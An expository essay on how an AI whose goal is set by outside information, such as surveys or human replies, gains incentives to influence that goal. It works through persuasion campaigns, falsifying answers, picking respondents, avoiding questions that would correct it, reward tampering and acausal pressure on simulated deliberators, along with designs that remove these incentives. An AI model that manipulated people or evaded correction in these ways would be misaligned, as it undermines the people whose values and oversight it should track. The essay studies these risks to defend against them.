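# When a learned value target depends on the world: how information requests let an AI influence its own goal

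## How asking for outside information lets an AI affect its own goal

Many proposals in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, deliberately leave the AI's goal unfinished. The designers write a procedure for working out what people value, and the AI maximises whatever the procedure returns. If the procedure uses data from the outside world, such as a survey result, then the goal depends on the data, and an AI that can affect the data can affect its own goal. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, named this problem "motivated value selection". He observed that an AI that learns values already has some values while it learns, and those can bias what it goes on to learn.

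The *value target* is what the designers ultimately mean the AI to maximise, even if the AI does not yet fully know it. The *value specification* is the rule or procedure that determines the value target. An *information request* is a step in a value specification that calls for data from the outside world. A *closed specification* has no such step, so it takes no data from the world after its authors have written it.

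### Why designers would use a procedure

In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) argues that the alternative to learning values, correctly listing by hand everything that counts as good, is difficult if not impossible. One of his examples is Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train a simple system to recognise happy faces and voices, then have a more intelligent system produce as many of them as it can. Soares points out that the second system would score highest by making vast numbers of cheap animatronic dolls that set off the recogniser, a flaw Hibbard later acknowledged. If the designers added a clause that only real humans count, the system might give people drugs. If they then forbade drugs, it might stimulate the pleasure centres of human brains directly. Each patch blocks one strategy, but the system still maximises the same count. Hardly anyone could write a rule by hand for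 finding cats in a video, so engineers train a recogniser on examples, and Soares suggests a similarly indirect approach for values.

Designers may also not know their own goals well enough to list them. Soares mentions the instruction to do what a person would want with more knowledge and more time to think, though nobody can yet say what that would be. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines the value of a possible world as how good the author would judge it to be after an idealised process of reflection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this family of approaches indirect normativity. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, suggests that the designers of a very powerful system may have more political motives. They may not want to impose their values on everyone else, or they may expect better results from counting many people's values.

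Nothing described so far requires new data, since a procedure could in principle run on what its designers had already stored. But designers cannot know in advance what people will want in new circumstances or which facts will matter. Soares describes a training set that includes happy people and suffering people but no animatronic imitations, because the distinction seemed too obvious to record. A safe learner would have to notice the gap and ask its operators about it. Soares also explains that designers cannot simply forbid the system to affect its operators, because any query affects the person who answers it, and a complete ban would therefore rule out queries.

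### A survey that decides the goal

Suppose a value specification has a single information request, a survey that asks a group of people to choose between two options, A and B. If most respondents choose A, the value target is A; otherwise it is B. Each option has a *reward function*, which gives each possible course of events a number for how good it is. With its resources, the AI can achieve a reward of 10 under A and 6 under B.

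The AI must act before it knows the result, so it compares its options by *expected value*: it multiplies each possible score by the probability of that score and adds up the products. If it leaves the respondents alone, A wins with probability 0.2, and the AI expects

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8.

It could instead run a persuasion campaign before the survey. The campaign costs 1 point whichever option wins and raises the probability of A to 0.9, so the AI expects

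0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 − 1 = 8.6.

It therefore persuades.

The 10 and the 6 measure only how much the AI can achieve by each standard, not whether the respondents are better off with A. The AI therefore has an incentive to steer towards the easier standard. Because the two differ by four points, a campaign that uses up one point increases the AI's expected score if it raises the probability of the easier standard by more than 0.25. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives a starker case. A child asks one parent which career to value and accepts the reply as final. Banking yields a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", so a child who knows this can choose the career by choosing which parent to ask.

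The persuasion campaign also loses reward by the standard of either goal. The AI ends with 9 instead of 10 if A wins, and 5 instead of 6 if B wins. It runs the campaign anyway, because doing so changes which goal applies. Armstrong and his co-authors call a learning process riggable when the AI's choice of actions can shift the process's expected result. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces their paper, states the general result that for every riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the AI's best policy gives up reward, with certainty, by the standard of every one of them.

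The incentive also depends on the units. Suppose the designers double every score under B. B still ranks all outcomes in the same order, and an AI that pursued B alone would behave as before. But the AI that is waiting for the survey expects 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 12 = 11.6 if it does nothing and 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 10 = 9.1 if it campaigns for A, so it drops the campaign and would accept a small loss in score to make B even more likely. By choosing how the two goals' scores are scaled relative to each other, the designers also determine which goal the AI tries to make more likely, probably without meaning to.

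### Ways to affect an answer

An AI that gains from a particular answer could persuade the respondents to give it. It could also falsify the data, choose whom to ask, choose the wording or timing of the question, or avoid asking.

An AI can falsify the answers it receives without changing anyone's opinions. In Armstrong's extreme case, the AI takes over the communication channel and feeds itself the answers. The AI in *Learning and manipulating learning* uses an even simpler method. It is supposed to find out whether humans prefer cake or death, and it could ask the guards. Instead, it ignores them, writes "cake" or "death" on the ground, depending on which is easier to maximise, and treats the writing as the truth.

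An AI can change people's minds by anything from honest argument to heavy pressure. Bribes and threats don't fit neatly into this category, since a bribed respondent may give the answer without coming to believe it. The change can also be slow. *How AI could workaround goals if rated by people*, a short and speculative forum post, raises the possibility that AI systems that talk with people, and perhaps one day raise children, could shift the beliefs of a majority over twenty or thirty years. A system whose goals depended on human ratings would then have a freer choice of goals.

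The choice of respondents can determine a survey's result. Baum divides any collective judgement into three decisions: who counts, how to measure each person's values, and how to combine the measurements. Each can be manipulated. A designer can count only allies, ask loaded questions, or gerrymander the groups. In Baum's most extreme case, someone kills everyone who holds a rival ethical view, and an AI built to follow the values of all living people then finds agreement. The forum post describes the reverse, in which an AI adds humanoid robots that pass for people and are counted as people. Baum has mainly human manipulators in mind, but an AI can manipulate the same decisions wherever the specification leaves them to it.

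An AI can influence the answers it gets through the wording and timing of its questions, without changing anyone in a lasting way. Armstrong suggests that it could ask certain questions when respondents are tired or unusually alert, and could use ambiguous terms or leading questions. He also points to the trolley problem, in which someone can save a group from a train either by diverting it onto one person or by pushing one person in front of it. The two cases are formally quite similar, but people tend to react to them differently. If the AI's task is to generalise from simple examples, it can present the version whose answer generalises in the direction it favours.

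An AI can also influence its goal by not asking. Armstrong gives the example of an AI that is evenly split between two goals, baking cakes and causing deaths, and that can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. It may ask which goal is right, and the reply then determines its goal. If it doesn't ask, it stays evenly split and causes three deaths, which it values at 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. When both replies are equally likely, asking is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, so it asks. But if it has deduced from earlier observations that the reply will be "cake", asking is worth only 1, the value of a single cake, so it doesn't ask and causes the deaths. Knowing what the reply would be doesn't change its goal, because under this specification only a reply it actually receives can do that.

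The survey has the same weakness if A is the default until a result comes in, because the AI can then score 10 by never sending the questionnaire.

### Three designs that look alike

In the survey example, the AI starts by giving A a probability of 0.2 and ends up certain of one option. Ordinary learning fits that description too. *Learning and manipulating learning* illustrates this with a coin that someone has flipped and left on a rock. An observer who may visit the coin in an hour gives heads a probability of one half, then looks and updates. Formally, this is a prior followed by an update on evidence, and the same description also applies if the observer can pick the coin up and turn it over.

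One design that fits the description makes the AI uncertain about a fixed goal. Suppose the value target is whichever option most people favoured on the day before the AI started running, and the AI uses the survey only to find out which option that was. It can still influence the replies, but not what people favoured that day. With a perfectly accurate survey, it could expect 6.8 points. Persuasion loses the AI a point and makes the replies less reliable evidence of the target, so it could expect at most 5.8 points by campaigning and has no reason to do so.

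In the first version of the example, whatever answer the AI receives becomes its value target, so there is no earlier fact for the replies to get right or wrong. Persuasion raises the expected value to 8.6. Falsifying the replies would raise it to the same level if it required giving up as much value and were equally likely to succeed.

The design that is easiest to overlook has a fixed goal, which is to maximise the degree to which people get what they want in each outcome, whatever they then want. An outcome in which most people want A and get it scores 10, and one in which most people want B and get it scores 6. Persuading people to want A benefits the AI here too, again giving an expected score of 8.6, because it makes the higher-scoring outcome more likely. Falsification does not help, since people who want B and receive A have not got what they want. Soares describes this hazard, noting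 that a system that models an operator's preferences and rates outcomes accordingly may give high ratings to actions that make those preferences easier to fulfil.

These differences affect which safeguards work. If an AI's goal changes with the answer it receives, secure data collection stops it from falsifying the answer but not from influencing it through persuasion. Locking the goal against any change doesn't stop an AI that maximises satisfied wants from using persuasion, because persuasion can change what people want without changing the AI's goal.

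### Influence on the answer and tampering with the reward

Researchers often discuss a related problem, in which an AI interferes with the signal that scores it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the intended reward function, which captures the task the user has in mind, from the implemented one, which is usually a program on a nearby computer. An AI can tamper with that program, with the human feedback that trains it, or with the information the program receives about the world.

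The running example is a grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. The user intends a point for each diamond and a penalty for each rock. Two tiles hold the numbers that the implemented reward function uses, and the agent can flip each number between −1 and +1 by stepping on its tile. An agent that maximises observed reward sets both numbers to +1 and collects both rocks and diamonds.

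The AI could also interfere after the survey has returned B, by overwriting the stored result with A or by feeding false readings to the sensor that measures its progress on B. Either act would break the link between the AI's score and the goal set by the survey. Persuasion before the survey leaves that link intact, because the survey returns A, the specification makes A the value target, and the AI really does pursue A. An auditor who compared the stored goal with the survey result, and the AI's later conduct with the stored goal, would find no discrepancy.

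The boundary is not perfectly sharp. Everitt and colleagues count interference with training feedback as a form of tampering with the reward function, and define such tampering by the conditions the user assumes will hold. On that definition, persuading the respondents is tampering if and only if the designers assumed the AI would leave them alone. A specification that mentions only the survey result does not record whether they assumed this.

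A standard remedy for tampering also works less well while the goal is undecided. The remedy, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber, is to have the AI score its plans with its current reward function, so that it gains nothing by installing an easier one later. But until the answer arrives, the AI has only a mixture of candidate goals. Armstrong shows the result in a version of the cake-and-death case where both replies are equally likely. Under the current even mixture, one cake is worth 0.5 and three deaths are worth 1.5. Asking leads to one cake or three deaths with equal probability and so scores 1, while not asking leads to three deaths and scores 1.5, so the AI chooses not to ask. Everitt and colleagues find the same tendency on their grid when the initial program wrongly rewards rocks. An agent that uses its current reward function, and foresees that a new one would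 redirect its later actions, avoids the user who would correct the program and gathers rocks.

### Five responses

One response is to write a closed specification, which leaves no answer for the AI to affect. Christiano (2012) attempted this in *A formalization of indirect normativity*. Another is to treat answers as evidence about a fact that is already settled. This makes the learning process what Armstrong and colleagues call uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the AI's actions do not affect. Some researchers would use the counterfactual answer, which is the one the request would have received if the AI had followed a default policy such as doing nothing. Indifference designs set the AI's rewards so that it expects the same value whichever answer comes back, and so gains nothing by changing it. The remaining view accepts that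 an AI that deals with people will influence them, and tries to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. Baum argues that designers cannot derive the standard for legitimacy from society's aggregate values, because the standard itself affects what those values turn out to be.

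## Defining the goal without any outside information

Christiano's 2012 proposal shows what writing a closed specification involves. He did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI, but as far as he knew, it was the first precisely stated goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible results.

### The 2012 proposal step by step

The definition starts with a mathematical description of one person, in the form of a program that returns what the person would do next given anything they see or hear. A brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces a particular brain, would work. The definition then places this emulated person in a hypothetical environment with a powerful computer and as much time as they want. They can study moral philosophy, correct their own mistakes, write helpful software, and eventually assemble a research team of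 more emulations. The values they finally settle on become the AI's value target.

Written out in full, this goal is a program that, if run for a very long time, would return the AI's utility, its score for how well things have gone. The goal is definite even if nobody runs the program, just as the number of primes below 10^100 is definite although no one has counted them. Mathematicians know that number is a little over 4 × 10^97, and an AI could reason about the emulated person's conclusions in the same way. It might be confident that the person would not want humanity destroyed long before it could say anything about their views on harder questions. Engineers could therefore give this goal to an AI that starts on weak hardware and improves itself later.

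One early critic compared the proposal to building a city on the Moon in order to work on global warming, because it hands the problem to imaginary people on imaginary computers. Defenders answered that the AI only has to predict what those people would conclude, not simulate them. That is right in principle, but an AI that found prediction too hard might decide to run the simulation anyway and seize enormous resources to do it. It is also hard to specify what would make an approximate prediction of a very long deliberation valid.

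The argument for such a roundabout definition is that it leaves the designers little to decide. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* notes that people do not agree on what "human values" means, and designers who use Christiano's definition need not settle that. They do need to describe a person accurately, which is hard but is at least a factual task, and a small error in that description is probably less dangerous than a small error in a list of values. A questioner in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* likes the 2012 design because it assumes less than the design discussed there about meta-ethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Christiano also thought that if a catastrophe is close, people should work on avoiding it and leave as much of the philosophy as they can to someone with more time.

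### Why ordinary action cannot change the result

Under the 2012 definition, the AI would lose a point by running the persuasion campaign from the survey example, and it would gain nothing. The people it persuades are alive, and the definition doesn't cover them. Even if the AI persuaded the person the designers had described, the description would not change.

Christiano hoped that an AI about as intelligent as its designers could still learn how the definition behaves from living people, by watching them or asking them questions. It would have no reason to manipulate or fake their replies, because it would use those replies only as evidence about the definition.

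The definition does contain some information about the world, since designers can describe a particular person only from records of that person. In a closed specification, those records all date from before the AI starts. Turning them into a description of the person alone is hard. Formal methods often look for the simplest account of the records, meaning the shortest program that outputs them (the length of this program is their Kolmogorov complexity). Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, warns that if the universe is deterministic and its laws are short, the best specification of a person's behaviour will essentially specify the universe, without isolating the person. He sees a similar problem if an agent with far greater resources is simulating the person.

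This hazard could make the definition inaccurate and also let the AI influence its own goal, because a program that reproduces the whole universe also reproduces the AI and everything it does. The designers might then believe their definition had no inputs while the AI's conduct was shaping the "person" inside it.

### What the deliberators do not know

The people inside the definition, the deliberators, know only what the designers put in at the start: the emulated person's memories and any records stored with them. Unlimited time helps them work on mathematics and the consistency of their own principles, but they cannot learn from it what people will want in fifty years, or whether some new kind of mind will exist by then and be able to suffer.

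With enough computing power, the deliberators might try to reconstruct the missing facts by simulating many simple sets of physical laws, searching for histories that contain the events they remember, and looking at what happens next. If the search succeeded, though, the later part of the history would include the AI, so their decision would depend on its behaviour.

Isolation could also harm their judgement. Emulated people who deliberate for centuries could become very twisted in ways that nobody outside can predict, or their small society could develop bad social pressures. One critic argued that if people can already describe how the process might go wrong, they must be judging it by some other standard, so its output cannot be the *definition* of human values. The argument seems sound, but it is a weaker objection to a proposal that aims only to be not terrible. A more practical doubt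 is whether the person chosen would be intelligent enough. The scheme would presumably fail with a fool, and nobody has shown that it would work with a reasonably intelligent person.

### Snapshots, conditional outputs and live requests

Designers can give the deliberators more facts without reopening the goal to influence by writing a frozen snapshot into the specification, such as an archive of surveys, laws, histories and scientific papers copied before the AI starts. This protection depends on including the archive's full text in the definition, so that the goal would stay the same even if the AI destroyed every physical copy. If the definition refers only to the file at a certain address, the AI can change its goal by editing that file. Influence could also have entered before the freeze if an earlier AI system helped write or select the material.

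A snapshot goes out of date, and it preserves whatever influences were shaping opinion when the designers took it. The questioner in *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suspects that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings, especially on the status contests they take part in. Some of those contests may lead people to want to lock in their views and prevent further reflection. A snapshot taken then would record that wish as if it were a considered judgement.

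The deliberators can handle change better by returning a rule instead of one verdict. They still receive nothing from outside after the start, but the rule covers circumstances they cannot observe. For example, it could favour whichever of A and B most people want at the time. When the AI applies the rule, it can again influence the outcome by changing the facts that the rule mentions, just as it can when its fixed goal is to satisfy people's wants.

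However, the deliberators can anticipate this, and they have a lot of time to do so. They could make the rule depend only on facts that the AI cannot alter, such as what people wanted before it started. They could also deduct points from any outcome that the AI reached through a persuasion campaign. In the survey example, a deduction of more than the 1.8 points that the AI gains from the campaign would remove the incentive. The deduction works only for campaigns that the rule's wording covers, so the deliberators have to specify in advance which kinds of influence count against the AI.

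One way to do this is to judge what the AI does as well as what results. Writing on Arbital, Christiano considers replacing a score for each possible world with a score for each possible action:

U′(a) = how good he would judge action *a* to be, after an idealised process of reflection.

The AI then takes the action with the highest expected U′. Christiano thinks that this may be easier to define, because actions are smaller and more familiar than whole worlds. The person reflecting also needs to be only as wise as the AI, since the AI cannot choose an action for benefits it cannot foresee. If the description of an action includes the circumstances in which the AI takes it, U′ is a conditional output, and the deliberators judge a persuasion campaign separately from other actions. The AI could then influence their verdict through the description, because if it could present manipulation as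 ordinary conversation, they would judge it as conversation.

The most flexible repair is a live request, in which the deliberators stop, send a question to the real world, and continue once they have the reply. They can ask about things nobody foresaw and cross-check one source against another. But the specification is no longer closed, because its result depends on the reply, and the AI may control every channel through which a reply could come. If the AI can predict what the deliberators will ask, it can also start influencing the reply long before the question arrives.

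A live request also fits badly with a program that nobody runs. Somebody has to know what the question is before anyone can answer it, so either a real computer must carry out the deliberation up to that step or the AI must infer what the deliberators would have asked. The second arrangement lets the AI affect the wording as well as the reply. (A later scheme, the question-answer counterfactual interval, uses the reply that people would have given without the AI's influence.)

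When the deliberators can foresee a question, a conditional output is better than a live request because they can account for the AI's influence before it happens. A live request is worth the risk only when they cannot formulate the question in advance.

### Influence through being reasoned about

Even with a closed specification, the AI may be able to affect the result without sending in any information. Readers of the 2012 proposal noticed this soon after it appeared. The deliberators are choosing a goal for an AI, so they have good reason to predict what the AI would do with each goal. If those predictions affect their choice, so do the AI's dispositions.

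Suppose the deliberators are choosing between an easy definition of utility, under which the AI can score 10, and a demanding one, under which it can score 6. They prefer the demanding definition as long as they expect the AI to carry it out properly. If the AI would do its best under either, they choose the demanding one and it scores 6. If the AI would instead work badly under the demanding definition and score 0, the deliberators foresee this and choose the easy one, so the AI scores 10 without ever having to work badly. The objector called this acausal control, meaning control through another party's prediction rather than through any physical effect on them.

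The danger comes from an AI that chooses a whole policy at once and counts how that policy affects anyone who predicts it. Updateless decision theory, which participants in the discussion had in mind, recommends choosing in roughly this way. An AI that takes the output as already settled and compares only the effects of its actions gains nothing from the threat, because working badly under the demanding definition turns a 6 into a 0. The reader who raised the objection came to see it as a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the emulated person returns.

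One reply was that the initial program should take no input and return its output blindly. Its proponent called the task a reverse AI-box problem. In the usual version, people try to keep a confined AI from talking its way out, but here the people inside the program must avoid letting the AI in. They should not run a copy of it, for the same reason they should not run any other dangerous AI.

The reply rules out messages from the AI, but the deliberators in the example worked out the AI's behaviour for themselves without receiving any. The designers can check that the code takes no input, but "Do not model the AI in detail until you know how to do it safely" is advice to the people inside, who could ignore it or follow it badly.

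Christiano thought the deliberators should let the AI in once they are powerful enough, because that is how they control it. A utility function usually assigns a number to each possible world, but his 2012 process may simply return one number, which the AI tries to maximize. Since the process has no inputs, the AI can affect the number only if the computation contains a model of the AI and its world. The deliberators would have to work out what the AI does and report how well things went, so the design depends on the kind of influence the objector feared.

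Another participant suggested that the AI should control the utility value but not the people who define that value. A further reader took Christiano to regard this separation as a useful safety rule that the deliberators might relax once they understood the theory well enough. If that reading is right, the protection is strong at first, when the deliberators can leave the AI out of their calculations, but later depends on their judgement about when it is safe to include it. They could keep the separation permanently by returning an ordinary function over worlds and never modelling the AI, but they would then be choosing a goal without studying how the AI would pursue it.

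The deliberators might also reason about agents other than the AI. The post *An argument against indirect normativity* mentions a further objection and reports that Christiano agreed it was serious. Its author withheld the details because the forum prohibited discussion of "basilisks", arguments in which merely thinking about a possible agent gives that agent power over the thinker. The replies indicate that the worry was blackmail. An outside agent could commit to a threat, and deliberators who worked out that the threat existed might change their output to avoid it.

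One respondent argued that the problem is not specific to this proposal, since blackmail endangers any AI that reasons in certain ways about other agents and lacks a reliable policy of not giving in. Another trusted the deliberators to notice the risk and refuse to bargain until they were ready, and thought a mistake in the outside AI's decision theory was more likely. The first point is fair, because a powerful AI would need some answer to blackmail whatever its goal. But the 2012 definition adds a risk of its own, because it gives ordinary human minds the means to simulate very capable agents and makes the AI's goal depend on what those humans do next.

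### Asking people in possible futures

Christiano later tried a different kind of definition in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center that is mainly about how to get an AI to report what it knows. Suppose an AI guards a diamond and predicts what the cameras will show. It may know that someone has tampered with the cameras, while a person watching the footage sees only a diamond that looks safe. The researchers want to train a "reporter" that answers questions from the AI's own knowledge. But training may instead produce a reporter that works out what a human would believe and says that.

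If such a reporter existed, designers could use its answers to define utility through a chain of delegation. People today can judge only the near consequences of an action, so the AI predicts different ways a person's near future could go, assuming it keeps them safe. The person then indicates which of the resulting future people they would trust to decide for them. Those people choose delegates from their own possible futures, and so on through many rounds. The delegates gradually become wise enough to hold opinions about the far future, and today's person defers to them on matters that he or she does not yet understand.

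Christiano explained the change when a reader asked what was wrong with the earlier version. His basic concern was that an AI might be able to acquire power, and so be dangerous, without being able to reason usefully about so abstract a definition of its goal. The new definition relies on fairly easy predictions about people, and on predictions about the future that any power-seeking AI should be able to make. A lesser concern was that the emulated people of 2012 live in conditions very unlike the real world and might reach bad, or at least different, conclusions. The new deliberators live in something like the actual world, with an AI to defend them, and ideally cannot distinguish themselves from its actual inhabitants.

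Defining the goal without outside information also keeps moral deliberation closer to its normal course. *How is ARC planning to use ELK* argues that if AI takes part in that deliberation, people should choose when and how, rather than being forced into it by competitive pressure to deploy a system.

The definition needs no survey of the people the AI will actually meet. The people who set the standard live in futures the AI predicts, which need not include the one it brings about. Christiano relies on this separation to avoid giving the AI a reason to manipulate anyone. However, the definition depends on the reporter. A reporter that gave the answers a human would expect could make a bad future look like a good one at every link of the chain. *Eliciting latent knowledge* says its methods might work in straightforward cases but, without further research, almost certainly won't work for large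 models that have learned to pursue goals of their own.

The same reader objected that the people at the far end of the chain may live in futures the AI considers very unlikely, and that an AI can seek power without being able to predict what people in such futures would think. Christiano replied that the delegates should closely resemble the people who will actually exist, and that the AI would reason about them abstractly, without predicting their statements in detail.

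The reader also asked how anyone would get such a person's opinion about today, when that person is thinking about their own life. Copying them into a simulated room to ask would recreate the artificial setting that Christiano wanted to escape. He proposed asking people only what they want for their own future, much as they might instruct their AI. Suppose the AI failed years earlier to gather the resources it would need to help them. It then fails to give them what they ask for in every continuation, which shows that the earlier choice was bad. The evaluation "backs up" and favours a different path. Ideally the people never learn that their replies can have this effect.

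Christiano conceded that the strong form of this plan probably cannot work. People in a possible future may grow wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. If they say so, the AI will avoid the path that led to them and they will never exist, so anyone who cares mainly about their own life has a reason to keep quiet. More generally, people might look for any sign that a possible future is their own and rate it above the rest. The AI could then no longer use evaluations of later outcomes to value earlier steps, and it would lose its incentive to gather resources early on. Christiano saw no way to restore that incentive without giving up the separation that protects people from manipulation.

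Christiano had no clear solution, though he thought many rival definitions of value suffer more from the same bias, including designs in which human overseers rate their own world against alternatives. The emulated person of 2012 would have less reason to favour one world over another, because he or she lives in none of the worlds being judged. But that detachment came from the artificial setting, which Christiano had abandoned partly because an AI might not be able to reason about the people in it.

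## Treating answers as evidence about a fact already settled

An AI can use a survey to learn about its goal without the replies determining that goal. The designers define the value target as a fact that is already settled when the AI starts, and the AI treats the replies as evidence about that fact. The AI could still corrupt the evidence, but it would gain nothing because the fact would not change.

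Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) is an early formal proposal for an AI that learns its goal. Dewey thought that reinforcement learning, which trains an agent to collect reward, could only produce agents whose goal is reward itself, and that this goal does not match human goals. His alternative agent has several candidate goals, called utility functions, and a rule that says how probable each one is, given everything the agent has done and observed. It rates a plan by

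expected value = Σ_h P(h | plan) × Σ_U P(U | h) × U(h).

Here *h* is a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and *U* is a candidate goal. For every possible history, the agent calculates how likely the plan is to produce it, how probable each goal would be after it, and how good it is by each goal.

The forum post *Value learners & wireheading* explains why the agent needs the probabilities it will have at the end, not its present ones. A drone has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is equally likely to be at home or at work, and it can check which before it sets out. Say that a correct delivery scores 1 and checking subtracts 0.1. If the drone judges its options by its present goal, an even mixture of the two deliveries, either destination is worth 0.5 and checking seems only to reduce that to 0.4. If it uses the goal it will have after checking, it expects to score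 0.9, so it checks.

Scoring by the later goal also creates the danger, because the agent gains from anything that shifts the final probabilities towards an easier goal. Dewey says that the agent cannot deliberately make one goal more probable as long as the probabilities are well-behaved, but the formula does not ensure that they are. Armstrong had proposals like Dewey's in mind when he described motivated value selection. *Value learners & wireheading* suggests a test for any such design. Its example is a system that learns from people's corrections to flag the 9s among images of handwritten digits. If pressing a magic button that rewrote human brains would have positive expected value for the system, the design is flawed, however harmless the task.

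### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the best-known model of a settled goal, now called an assistance game. A person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on a parameter, θ, that stays fixed throughout the game. Only the person observes θ, but both players know at the start how probable each value is. Because they share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot to learn, so the designers don't need to add teaching or learning as a separate objective.

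In the survey example, let θ be the option most people favoured the day before the AI started. As before, the AI expects 6.8 points with an accurate survey, and only 5.8 if it runs the persuasion campaign, even if the replies somehow stay accurate.

A successful campaign would make the replies much less accurate. Suppose that it raises the probability of the reply "A" from 0.2 to 0.9 by winning over populations that had favoured B, and that pursuing the wrong option scores nothing. Because the AI knows about its own campaign, it gives A a probability of only 0.2 / 0.9, or about 0.22, when it receives the reply "A". Before the cost of the campaign, pursuing A is then worth about 2.2 and pursuing B about 4.7. The AI would therefore pursue B whatever the reply, and it expects 0.8 × 6 − 1 = 3.8, which is less than it expects if it leaves the respondents alone.

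An AI like this would even give up some points to get an accurate survey result. With no survey, it would pursue B and expect 4.8 points, so an accurate result is worth 2 points to it. It also has a reason to stop anyone else from tampering with the replies.

Researchers at first solved only small assistance games. Most of the earlier work that *AssistanceZero* (2025) reviews used small grids, about ten possible reward parameters or fewer, and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. The environment in *AssistanceZero* has about 10^400 possible reward parameters, which is closer to the variety of things people might want from an assistant. A longer list of candidate goals is more likely to include the right one, but the AI still has to know how a person's behaviour relates to each goal.

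### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

The mathematics in Armstrong and colleagues covers both surveys that set the goal and surveys that report it. An AI takes *n* actions and receives an observation after each one, and the full sequence of actions and observations is the complete history *h*. An environment, μ, gives the probability of each observation after each action. The AI does not know which environment it is in, so it starts with a prior, ξ, which assigns a probability to each possible environment. The learning process is the rule P(R | h), which gives the probability of each reward function *R* after each complete history. This definition is deliberately broad and includes rules that nobody would normally call learning, such as "the goal is whatever the AI writes on the ground".

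A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if there is some rule, η, that assigns probabilities to reward functions from the environment alone and reproduces the learning process for every history:

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) × P(μ | h, ξ).

The AI's history appears on the right-hand side only as evidence about which environment it is in.

Being *unriggable* is a weaker condition than being uninfluenceable. After any history, the AI has a mixture of candidate reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. A process is unriggable if, from every point along the way, the average of the possible final mixtures is the same whatever policy the AI follows. The mixture can change as the AI learns, but the AI cannot plan to move it in a particular direction. When the survey sets the goal, leaving the respondents alone gives an average of 0.2 A + 0.8 B, while the campaign gives 0.9 A + 0.1 B, so that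 process is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because beliefs about a fixed environment must average out to the prior, however the AI gathers evidence.

The child who asks one parent which career to value can be in any of three positions, which differ only in the child's prior about the parents. In all three, the rule is that the first reply settles the question.

| What the parents would say | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the mother | Chance of "banker" if the child asks the father | Learning process |
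| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same thing, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Any of the four combinations, all equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother "banker", the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree on a career for their child, their agreement is a fact about the family that the child can discover by asking either one. If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child picks the career by choosing which parent to ask.

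When all four combinations are equally likely, the child cannot favour either career by choosing whom to ask. But no fact about the family determines the goal. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who asks the mother becomes certain that the goal is banking, while a child who asks the father becomes certain that it is medicine. If a fact about the family determined the goal, both conclusions would have to be correct for the same family, which is impossible, so the process is influenceable.

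### What an AI can do without rigging

An unriggable process can still let the AI replace learning with something worthless. In *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, an earlier post by Armstrong, an agent can either wait for a human to confirm its goal or choose the goal at random. The two goals are equally likely either way, so a process that accepts both methods is unriggable. But if the human is slow, the agent does better by choosing at random. Suppose A and B are equally likely to win the survey, and waiting for the result loses the AI a point. If the AI can toss a coin instead, it expects 8 points from the coin and 7 from the survey, so it tosses the coin and never learns what people think.

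Armstrong and colleagues give an example in which the AI reverses its goal. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a game of chess. On heads, the agent plays white and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails, it plays black and its reward function gives 1 if black wins. Before the toss, the agent can flip a switch that swaps the two reward functions but leaves the sides alone. Whether or not the agent flips the switch, it has a probability of 1/2 of getting each reward function, so the process is unriggable. But if it flips the switch, it is always rewarded for its opponent's win. Losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent flips the switch. The definition of unriggability does not prevent this, because it averages over the reward functions regardless of which side the agent is playing when it receives each one.

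Riggable processes allow the kind of waste seen in the persuasion campaign. Suppose the child's mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and asking the mother loses the child 1 point by either standard. If banking is the right goal, asking the mother scores 9 and asking the father scores 10; if medicine is the right goal, the scores are 0 and 1. Asking the father is better under either goal, yet the child asks the mother, because her answer makes banking the goal and yields 9 points, while the father's answer makes medicine the goal and yields 1.

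Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy under an unriggable process never makes a sacrifice of this kind, in which another policy is certain to do better by every candidate reward function. Their Theorem 7 makes the earlier result about relabelling exact: a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling leads the best policy to make such a sacrifice. Relabelling means replacing each reward function with another while preserving how they mix. The proof constructs the new rewards around two actions that lead to different average goals. Call the actions "left" and "right". Going left leads to goal 1 and going right leads to goal 2, with these scores:

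| Action | Score by goal 1 | Score by goal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 1 | −1 |
| Right | 2 | 0 |

Going right scores one point higher than going left under either goal. But an agent that goes left ends up with goal 1 and a score of 1, while an agent that goes right ends up with goal 2 and a score of 0, so the agent goes left. The theorem implies that a riggable process gives no protection against wasting reward in this way if the goals assign scores like these. Whether a riggable AI wastes reward in practice depends on the scores its actual goals assign.

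### How much protection does the stronger property give?

By Theorem 4, for every unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, possibly with a larger set of environments, that gives the same probabilities for all observations and the same average reward function after every history. Each policy therefore has the same expected reward under both processes, so the same policies are best for an AI that maximises expected reward.

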